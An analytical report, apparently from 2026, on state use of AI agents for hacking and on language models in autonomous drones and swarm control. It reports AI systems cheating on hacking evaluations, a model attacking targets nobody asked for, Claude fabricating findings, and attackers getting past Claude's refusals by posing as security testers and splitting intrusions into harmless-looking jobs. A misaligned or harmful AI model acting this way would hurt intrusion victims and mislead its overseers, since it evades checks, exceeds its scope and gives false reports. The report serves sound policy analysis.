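The best available hint about whether agents can avoid detection comes from Irregular's set of 22 short tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94. On evasion, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. The set is small, so this is only weak evidence that evasion is improving more slowly than the other skills. An agent that can take over a network but gets caught half the time is a serious problem for a spy agency, because defenders who notice an intrusion can close the way in, repair the flaw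 the attackers used and perhaps work out who sent them. A criminal who only wants to lock up a company's files for ransom has less to lose from being noticed.

Real networks are also less tidy than test networks. The designers of a simulation put weaknesses in it and know that a route to the end exists, whereas a real organisation may have undocumented old software or no usable weakness on the day. An agent can also benefit from accidents of the test. In RAND's tests, one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that cheats may still be a skilled hacker, but its score partly reflects weaknesses in the test. In AISI's simulations, Astra has also gone after targets that nobody asked it to attack, which is a problem of control more than of skill.

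Other features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are. AISI stopped each attempt at the 32-step attack after 100 million tokens, and the newest models were still improving when they reached that limit. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, no model AISI tested had finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A full run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a thousand runs would cost a government about $85,000. AISI used a much lower limit and a simple scaffold for its short problems to keep the results comparable over time. It says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

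The tests also exclude help from skilled people. OpenAI stopped its experts from helping Astra to find out what the model could do alone. It notes that researchers who use such agents normally direct them, suggest lines of attack and steer them away from dead ends. A state hacking unit would have people who can do this and, in some cases, access to the target gained years earlier. With that help, an agent could probably get into systems that no unaided agent has breached in a test. The unit would then have little reason to let the agent work alone, except where it has many more targets than staff.

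## Government hacking operations that have used commercial models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using its agent Claude Code and traced it to a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it judged to be working for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run largely without human intervention.

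Anthropic's report is one of the most detailed public descriptions of a state using a commercial model as a hacking agent, but even Anthropic says that people picked every target and made the main decisions. Almost all public information about the main American case, the National Security Agency's use of Claude Mythos, comes from unnamed sources.

### GTG-1002

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins but gave no exact number and named no victims. The company spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

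The hackers used Claude without altering the model. They built software that divided each intrusion into small jobs and gave these to several copies of Claude at once. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the hackers claimed to work for security companies doing defensive tests, and each job looked harmless on its own. Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught the group because the activity went on for so long, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

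Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and then stepped in mainly to approve the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further inside, and the final choice of which data to take and keep.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a flaw, build an attack and explore the network behind it, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours on a victim's database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that people were involved only at "a few critical chokepoints", according to The Verge Today.

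The approvals gave the operator less control than they might seem to. In the database example, Claude had already copied out the passwords and created a hidden account for getting back in before the operator approved the final selection of data. An operator who wanted to limit the damage would have had to step in earlier.

Anthropic doesn't explain what the 80 to 90 per cent is a share of. Claude sent thousands of requests at the busiest times, several per second, so it performed most of the individual actions. But the operators' share would be much larger if the figure measured important decisions.

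A state might want such a system because one operator could run many attacks at once. Going by the times in the first example, an operator who spends 10 minutes on each hour of Claude's work could keep 6 attacks going, and one who spends 2 minutes on each four hours could keep 120 going. The real number must have been lower, because the operators had to check everything. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic regards such errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

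### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers outside Anthropic soon complained that its report contained almost nothing they could check. Companies that expose a hacking group often publish the addresses of its servers and digital fingerprints of its software, so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published neither. It also gave no grounds for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state, and outsiders can't question the victims because they don't know who they are. Some researchers doubted that the attackers had got so much independent work out of a model that often made mistakes when other people used it.

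Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells Claude to network defenders. It ends its report by urging security teams to try AI for defence.

These doubts have partial answers. The group relied mainly on free, widely used security tools, so it probably left little distinctive software that could identify it, though that doesn't explain the missing server addresses. Anthropic could see only activity on its own service, not inside the victims' networks. Anthropic also published an embarrassing account of its product's fabrications, which a pure advertisement would have left out.

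The claim about independent work is harder to assess. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September, was reliable only on tasks that would take an expert up to about 16 minutes. A model at that level would be unlikely to manage hours of skilled hacking in a single run. But the group's scaffold split the work into short tasks, people checked the results, and the attacks on most of the roughly 30 targets apparently failed. Anthropic's description of the method is therefore believable, although outsiders can't verify the percentage of the work it says the model did independently.

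### The NSA and Claude Mythos

In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, was nevertheless using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. Axios relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

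The first accounts suggested that the NSA was using Mythos defensively. eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* stated that the agency was scanning its own systems for weaknesses. This went further than Axios's report, which had said that the NSA's use was unclear and that other organisations were mostly scanning their own systems.

In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to help staff use the model and adapt it to particular tasks. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* reports that the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations, but expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or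 Iran.

"Offensive" can cover several activities. A spy agency might use Mythos only to find flaws in software and write attacks that its officers then carry out, or it might give the model a target and let it carry out the attack itself. The first use would resemble Anthropic's tests of the model, in which nobody is attacked. None of the published accounts describes the second use, so the accounts are weak evidence that the NSA has an autonomous hacking system.

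The legal basis for the deliveries to the NSA was also unclear. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* said they were exempt from the Pentagon's ban, while CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* only inferred that there must have been a waiver. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) called the arrangement legally murky.

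Temporary export controls on Mythos 5, a newer version of Mythos, and Fable 5 began on 12 June. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, the order allowed only US citizens to use them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so it shut both models off for nearly everyone. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 as a result, according to two people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, though one of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The loss of access was unrelated to the two safeguards that Anthropic had fought over with the Pentagon.

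That month, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems", according to Defense One. Many people online took this as proof of a huge jump in hacking ability. The Economist's defence editor later wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood, and the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's own networks to find weaknesses. He added that the testers had since lost access to Mythos, because their permission came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected security users.

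Public evidence for the separate claims varies a good deal:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The NSA had access to Mythos Preview in April | Two unnamed sources |
| Anthropic engineers worked inside the NSA | Unnamed sources; neither side has publicly confirmed it |
| The NSA used Mythos against foreign networks | Unnamed sources; no operation or target is public |
| NSA testers used Mythos on the government's own networks | A senator's account of a private conversation, corrected by an unnamed official |
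| Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 | Unnamed sources, including the official who corrected the senator |
| The government restricted Mythos 5 | Anthropic's public statement |

In June, WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had confirmed the reported use. Spy agencies rarely confirm such things, so the NSA's silence is weak evidence either way. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that Anthropic began restoring Mythos to selected organisations late that month, with the government's permission. It is not public whether the NSA's analysts regained access. The agency has been open about its interest in AI models, however. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that it was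 taking a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing new models.

### What other states have done

In many of the remaining cases, hackers used models for particular tasks. In November 2025, Google reported that Russian hackers had used language models to generate commands for their malware, according to The Verge Today. Ten months later, Anthropic said it had disrupted a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign that used Claude.

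Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that Iranian hackers used Claude to build and deploy a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks. Another Iran-linked user had Claude combine satellite images, ship-tracking data and photo captions to locate US naval forces and recommend targets. Nikita Shah, a researcher at CSIS, told CBS News that such users were improving "the way they already operate".

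Some governments used Claude for surveillance rather than for breaking into computer systems. In Mali, one consultant to the security authorities built a system that collects data from mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. A Chinese religious affairs office replaced many teams of analysts with one office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

All the cases except the Google one come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters reported that AI directly carried out or coordinated a majority of the operations in the report, often with people supervising. But according to CyberScoop, Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical.

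Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to help move through a network after breaking in. The sample isn't limited to state hackers, and it misses anyone who uses a model that Anthropic can't monitor.

American allies have been more open about their defensive work. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how Poland's cyber defence team used the company's models to help find six flaws in a manufacturer's network equipment. People directed the research and checked the results on real devices. Participants in a 2026 exercise organised by a NATO-affiliated cyber centre built and deployed hacking agents, with an emphasis on human oversight.

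China and North Korea have gone further towards letting agents act. Their hackers have used ARTEX, a free scaffold for testing network security that a user called Autumn-27 published in July 2026. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. News accounts of the attacks don't identify the language model that ARTEX ran on, so it isn't certain that the hackers used a commercial one. By November, Microsoft had seen two North Korean groups and several Chinese ones use ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The Chinese groups included Salt Typhoon, which had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by the end of 2024.

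Microsoft's best-documented case is Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Over five days in October, the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that more than 151,000 attempts failed, about 460 per account, and that Microsoft saw none succeed.

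The group did much better with stolen credentials for a backup service run by ConnectWise, a company that sells software for managing other companies' computers. Customers had already given that service access to their systems. Greig (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that most of the group's attempts failed, but that in several cases it gained privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft cautioned that a successful login did not necessarily mean the group had seen or taken a customer's data (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*).

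In December the New York Times reported that officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to get into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the CIA system was unclassified, that investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive, and that an FBI alert about ARTEX in November did not mention these breaches or blame China for them. China denied involvement.

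### What an operation needs besides a model

The Storm-0940 case helps show what an agent can and can't contribute to a hacking operation. Such an operation needs a way in. Password guessing is an old technique that ordinary scripts can perform very quickly, and adding an agent didn't make it work. The ConnectWise credentials did work, because they gave access that customers had already granted.

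An agent can find some ways into a network by itself. In one ARTEX case that Help Net Security describes, an agent searched public software projects for credentials published by mistake, and within five minutes of starting it was taking data from a victim's cloud storage for secrets. The New York Times reported that such tools flood targets with attempts to use known, unfixed flaws, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. These methods suit a group that will take any careless victim. They are much less useful to an intelligence service ordered to enter one well-defended ministry, which may need a recruited employee, access to a supplier or a previously unknown flaw, though the best models can now help with finding such flaws.

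Hackers also need **attack infrastructure**: servers to work from, accounts that don't lead back to them, and somewhere to put stolen data. GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffold, whereas a group in late 2026 could download one and save considerable programming work. The group would still have to rent and disguise the servers. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the public internet. Many may belong to legitimate testers, but leaving them exposed suggests poor tradecraft.

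Commercial models can now do part of the work of studying a target. Claude mapped the networks of GTG-1002's victims, worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems, and sorted the data by its likely intelligence value. But before Claude started, people had decided whether each company was worth the diplomatic consequences of being caught inside it.

Agents are worst at secrecy. By default, ARTEX does not hide its bursts of requests, quick retries and machine-speed jumps between stages of an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that later ones may not. Operators can change their network addresses fairly easily, but the pattern of behaviour is harder to disguise. If a group uses a company's hosted model, the company can also see its requests. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the records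 that GTG-1002 had left behind. Running an open-weight model privately avoids that exposure but doesn't make the attack itself harder to detect.

An agent can't provide the legal authority for an operation. An American service needs a basis in law and, if the model is restricted, permission to use it. The NSA's testers lost Mythos when their permission lapsed, although the model still worked. Authority is a weaker barrier to a foreign spy service, whose own government normally approves of its work. Trump said "We spy on China, they spy on us" when asked about the suspected Chinese breaches.

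### New ability, or the same work faster

In the recorded cases, large hacking services have mainly gained speed and scale from AI agents. GTG-1002 used ordinary tools, and Microsoft found that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques". The services involved could already break into companies before they had agents, but they lacked enough people to try hundreds of companies at once. Storm-0940 tried more than 2,250 customer environments through the ConnectWise connection.

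Scale can still change what a state is able to do. A service with few operators used to ignore most minor targets, which gave unimportant ministries some protection. If an operator needs only a few minutes to approve each attempt, the service can try them all. The same applies to surveillance, where Mali's authorities apparently needed one consultant for a system that once would have taken a team.

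Finding unknown software flaws is the most likely way for a model to give an intelligence service a new ability, but mostly for smaller services. For decades the NSA has employed people who can do this, so a strong model helps it find more flaws, sooner. A service without such specialists could gain a skill it never had, if it can get a good enough model and someone who can tell a real flaw from one the model invented.

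But defenders have the same models. WinBuzzer reports that the organisations in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos. Once customers install the fix for a flaw, a spy agency that had kept the flaw secret can no longer use it against them. An agency with better tools for finding flaws may therefore also need to replace its stock of flaws more often.

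## Fitting a commercial model to a weapon

Hacking suits a commercial model fairly well, because computers accept typed commands and a delay of a few seconds between commands rarely matters. A weapon has to find and hit a physical target, often a moving one. Ukraine's attack drones are the best-documented case of AI doing this in a war. The AI on board is usually a small program that is trained to recognise vehicles and other objects in video and can't hold a conversation or write code.

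### What an autonomous weapon has to do

An attack drone that works alone has five jobs, and different equipment or software usually does each one:

| Job | What it involves | What usually does it today |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Collecting a picture of the surroundings | Cameras, some of which detect heat |
| Navigate | Working out the drone's position and flying to the right area | An autopilot with satellite positioning, or software that compares the ground below with stored satellite images |
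| Recognise | Finding an object in the picture and labelling it | A small image-recognition model |
| Decide | Choosing whether to attack that object | Usually a person |
| Guide | Keeping the object in view and steering into it | Tracking software connected to the flight controls |

An image-recognition model, like a chat model, consists of weights, but it has far fewer. People mark the trucks, tanks and guns in a large set of pictures, and training adjusts the weights until the model can mark such objects in new pictures. For each object it finds, the model returns a box around part of the image, a label such as "truck" and a score for how good the match is. Tracking software then follows the box from one video frame to the next.

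A drone can automate most of these jobs without being an autonomous weapon, because the Pentagon's definition depends on who selects the target. The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, a Californian start-up. Neros says the Archer AI, its winning design in a Pentagon drone competition, can fly itself to "an operator-selected target" after losing contact (Military Times, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*, 2026). The Archer AI is semi-autonomous because a person selects the target.

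### Ukraine's drones

Russian jammers fill drones' radio frequencies with noise, which cuts the link between a drone and its operator. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that this was partly why Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025, came away disillusioned. Automatic guidance avoids the problem by taking over for the last part of the flight, which Forces News puts at 500 metres. The software locks on to the target, so the drone no longer needs the radio link to hit it.

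CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that automatic navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That reduces the average number of drones needed for each hit from between 5 and 10 to fewer than 2, which agrees with CSIS's finding that one or two drones at the front could now do the work of eight or nine. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, but some of the people interviewed sell these systems, and the crews counted a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success.

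The equipment is small and fairly simple. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that contains a camera and a computer. Manufacturers can fit it to many kinds of drone. The company says the module locks on to a target from 1 km away and can hit a vehicle moving at 64 km/h. ZIR trained the software on publicly available data.

Such drones were rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to Axe, automatic guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used that many Hornets in three months. The Hornet is just one type of mid-range drone, with a range of more than 200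 km, and Ukraine now uses as many Hornets in a quarter as all the AI-enhanced drones it ordered in 2024.

Total drone production has also grown greatly. Ukraine planned to build 8 to 9 million short-range attack drones in 2026, according to a serviceman quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). It isn't clear what share would have automatic guidance.

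Some drones get past jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands without any radio signal, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A drone that flies 200 km can't realistically trail a cable, so automatic guidance matters more at long range.

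Ukraine's defence ministry says an operator flies each of its mid-range drones to a chosen area, where software takes over (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, 2026). The software compares roads and rivers with stored satellite images to find the drone's position, picks out military equipment in the video, marks a target and steers the drone into a dive.

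This goes further than the Archer AI, whose operator picks the particular target. If the operator chooses only an area and the software chooses the vehicle, the drone is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Rozouvan likewise describes the Hornet's tracking system as built for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". But neither account shows how often crews let the software choose the target. An operator with a working video link might still pick the vehicle or call off the attack. CSIS found that people were still making the decisions to attack, though its figures are mostly from 2024.

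The software also makes mistakes. A drone pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles driving over uneven ground. Russian crews have painted vehicles with zebra stripes to confuse the software. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025, found that such drones still needed an operator to identify targets, and people to retrain the software for new surroundings.

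### Why a chat model makes a poor pilot

A large chat model would be too slow to steer these drones. Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and a model takes two seconds to process a picture and reply:

25 m/s × 2 s = 50 m

A drone flying at 90 km/h travels 50 metres in the two seconds a chat model takes to send a correction. A truck moving at 64 km/h travels 36 metres in that time, so the correction is based on an outdated picture. An image-recognition model that handles 30 frames a second gets a new picture every 0.83 metres of flight. Over the last 500 metres, which take 20 seconds, it processes 600 pictures, while the chat model gives 10 replies.

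Some of the delay comes from the network, so running the model on the drone would help if the drone had enough memory. A trillion-parameter model needs about 500 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. According to CSIS, the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. Jetson Orins have 4 to 64 GB of memory, so even the largest has about an eighth of what the model needs.

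Power is an even harder limit. Holding 500 GB would take four data-centre chips with 141 GB of memory each. Each chip can draw about 700 watts, so the four could draw 2,800 watts together. A 200 watt-hour battery, a plausible size for a mid-sized attack drone, would run them at full power for about four minutes, with nothing left for the motors. The same battery could run a 25-watt onboard computer for eight hours. A server containing the four chips would also weigh far more than the drone.

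These limits depend on the size of the vehicle. A warship has generators, cooling and room for a server, so it could run a very large open-weight model with no outside connection. Aiming a ship's gun at incoming missiles would still require faster software, but the large model could do slower work such as planning.

### Ways round the limits

The simplest way round these limits is to use a smaller model. Rounded to 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB, and one with 70 billion takes up 35 GB. Both fit on the largest Orin, but fitting is not enough. For each token (word fragment) that an ordinary language model writes, the computer has to read all the weights from memory. The largest Orin can read about 200 GB a second:

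200 ÷ 35 ≈ 6 tokens a second for the 70-billion model

200 ÷ 4 = 50 tokens a second for the 8-billion model

An order of 20 tokens would then take the larger model about 3.5 seconds, during which the drone flies almost 90 metres. The smaller model would need 0.4 seconds, in which the drone flies 10 metres. These figures assume the models run at their best possible speeds, and real speeds are lower. A small model on board could therefore handle occasional choices, such as interpreting a new order or deciding which of two areas to search first, while other software does the steering. It would also be much less capable than the frontier models that make people worry about this scenario.

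A vision-language-action model is designed to control a machine directly. It takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the red cup on the shelf", and returns movement commands instead of words. Developers usually start with a model that handles text and pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots carrying out instructions. Users can then describe a new task in plain language without training a new model for it.

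Most work on these models has involved robot arms and other slow machines. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, controlled a robot arm, and its largest version could give only one to three commands a second. At that rate, an attack drone would fly 8 to 25 metres between commands. Newer designs reduce this delay by pairing a large, slow model that interprets the instruction with a small, fast one that controls the movement. Ukraine already uses a similar arrangement, with an operator in place of the large model.

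A vision-language-action model would be harder to test as a weapon than an image-recognition model. Image recognition is a single task, so testers can measure how often the model mistakes a tractor for a tank. A model that accepts any instruction can misunderstand it in more ways than testers can try. The accounts of Ukraine's drones describe ordinary image recognition and tracking, and none mentions a vision-language-action model.

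The third approach keeps the large model on the ground, where it gives orders to many drones at once. The orders might be to search a valley or to move five kilometres east, so a few seconds' delay does little harm. Each drone flies itself with a small program of its own. In 2026, the Pentagon asked companies to offer AI models for this job.

### The Pentagon's drone swarm contest

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns one person's orders into instructions for a mixed group of drones and unmanned boats and vehicles. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), commanders would give orders by voice, text or touch, for example to move all the unmanned boats five kilometres east. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, ran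 the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) describes the rules for entrants. The software had to work over an intermittent connection and might eventually have to run without the cloud. It also had to show operators accurately which machines they could still reach, to prevent "false assumptions of control". Without this, an officer who believes that a drone is waiting for permission may find out too late that it has been acting alone.

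The contest began with software and was to move on to real vehicles. Its later phases covered sharing information about targets and, finally, everything from "launch to termination", so the Pentagon plainly wanted it to lead to weapons. Most of what is public about the AI companies' part comes from Bloomberg, which relied largely on unnamed people and on documents it had seen:

| Company | What it offered | Result |
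|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An open model, in two partners' bids, to turn spoken commands into digital instructions | Both bids selected |
| Anthropic | Claude, to turn a commander's orders into instructions and coordinate the fleet | Not selected |
| Google | Not public | Selected, then withdrew |
| SpaceX and xAI | Work across the whole project | Selected |

OpenAI had a small part in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition. Its model would not operate the swarm, choose targets or connect to weapons, according to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times. A spokesperson called the company's involvement "cursory" and said two existing partners had chosen to use its open-source model. In one bid, led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition, another company's software controlled the drones. But a diagram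 in that bid placed OpenAI's model between the human operator and the drones, so a mistake in translating the operator's commands could send the whole swarm to the wrong place.

Some defence officials were worried about this. Several people told Bloomberg that the Pentagon should use generative AI (models that produce text or images) only to translate orders, not to control how drones behave. But translating an order may still involve choices. An order to "cover the bridge" has to be turned into positions for particular drones, and whichever program sets those positions partly determines what the drones do.

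Anthropic submitted its bid while it was arguing with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. According to a person quoted in ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), Anthropic believed the work stayed within its own limits because a human could monitor and stop the swarm, and Claude would not choose targets. But the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons includes those that people can stop. Claude's not choosing targets is a stronger reason, at least for Claude's own part, but the swarm could still have become an autonomous weapon if Claude coordinated it and other software picked the targets. Anthropic also proposed a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and testing autonomous weapons safely.

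Google withdrew on 11 February, officially citing a lack of resources. Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Google's spokesperson did not answer questions about the review. That spring, the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", which suggests that any objection applied only to this project.

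SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on every part of the project, while OpenAI limited itself to functions such as voice control, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. In 2015, Musk had signed an open letter warning about autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon had planned a six-month contest, but it was still running after ten months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that in November the department announced that the programme had advanced and promised to publish the results at the end. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that the judges tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload. Until the results come out, outsiders can't tell whether a language model worked well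 as an interpreter for drones or which companies are still taking part.

The contest also depends on whether drones can work together, which they have barely done in combat. In a true swarm, the drones share information and adjust when some are lost. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* points out that drone light shows, often given as an example of swarms, follow routes fixed in advance. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine. In a Pentagon test on 8 January, one drone led three others against three simulated tanks. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a single person had chosen the targets.

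### Can a model in the cloud run an autonomous weapon?

OpenAI argued in February that its contract for classified networks could not lead to fully autonomous weapons. One of its reasons was purely technical:

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs edge deployment, meaning that the model runs on the weapon itself.
2. Under the contract, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud.
3. Therefore the Pentagon can't use them to power fully autonomous weapons.

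OpenAI didn't explain the first premise, but speed and jamming are the obvious reasons for it. A model in a distant data centre can't steer a drone through its last 500 metres, and it is useless once the link fails. The Pentagon anticipated software that runs without the cloud in its contest rules, which suggests that its planners have the same concern. The argument holds if "powering" a weapon means flying it.

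The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't mention where the software runs. A cloud model could select a target while smaller software on the drone does the rest. If a drone circles an area for ten minutes with a working link, a model that takes two seconds per reply has time for 300 replies. For a fixed target such as a fuel depot, even a one-minute delay would hardly matter. Language models that suggest targets to officers already do much of this work, and an army could turn those suggestions into orders by removing the officer's approval step from its software.

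An enemy can jam the link, which is a good reason to expect armies to prefer onboard software against a strong opponent, but it doesn't make a connected weapon impossible. Many opponents have no serious jamming equipment, and a weapon that works only while connected is still autonomous during that time. Armies also put great effort into keeping links open. After Russia lost access to Starlink's satellite internet in 2026, it turned to networks in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another, according to The Strategist. Fibre-optic cables can also keep links open at short range.

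OpenAI could also reply that its classifiers would catch such a use. Classifiers are a serious safeguard, but OpenAI can see only the question and the answer, and may not see how the answer is used. A request to pick the most important vehicle in an image looks the same whether an analyst reads the answer or a program passes it straight to a drone. OpenAI's engineers might find out which was happening if they worked with the customer and the customer told them.

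The reply about monitoring also replaces the technical argument with a different one. If OpenAI needs classifiers to stop the Pentagon from using a cloud model to choose targets, then keeping the model in the cloud doesn't make that use impossible. Cloud-only deployment prevents the model from piloting the weapon, but the other protections have to prevent it from choosing the targets.

The argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's open models, because the cloud-only terms don't cover them. In the drone contest, two of OpenAI's partners put an open model into their bids, though OpenAI itself didn't enter. The company said that if a partner was selected, it would make sure any use followed its policies. It could probably hold a partner to them, but a foreign army could ignore them, as the PLA researchers ignored Meta's licence.

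### Whether a state needs a chat model at all

A state probably doesn't need a chat model to build a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself. Homing missiles have steered themselves for decades. Ukrainian companies have added target recognition with free software and small models. CSIS found that several specialised models were much more accurate on drone footage than one comprehensive model. Small models also run on cheap chips, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

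ZIR is already using a free autopilot program to try to build a drone that can find and attack targets within a set zone without communication. If it succeeds, it would have an autonomous weapon with no language model in it. A company's refusal to sell Claude or ChatGPT for weapons would not affect this work.

Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst, told UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that these drones' software compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" what is going on as an operator does. ZIR's software can label an object as a civilian car or a minivan, but the label doesn't show whether the passengers are soldiers or a family leaving the area. Another expert in the same article warned that a drone sent 200 km alone could develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

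A more general model might do better at this. It could consider a written order and a report that civilians are on the road along with what the camera shows, while a simple recogniser only draws boxes around objects and labels them. That is the best argument for putting a chat model into a weapon, but these models can make confident statements with no basis in fact, and mistakes in this kind of judgement would do the most harm. Anthropic refused to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons partly because it considered the model too unreliable. A state that cares little about civilian deaths would gain less from the extra judgement, since a simple recogniser can already find trucks.

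A chat model seems more useful for commanding many machines, because it can interpret loosely worded orders and divide the work among different vehicles. A state could instead use ordinary planning software with menus, which is slower for the operator but more predictable.

Chat models can also help people build weapons. Programmers can use one to write flight software or sort training images. Much of this work looks the same as civilian work on delivery drones or security cameras, so the model's supplier would find it hard to detect, and the finished weapon would contain no trace of the model.

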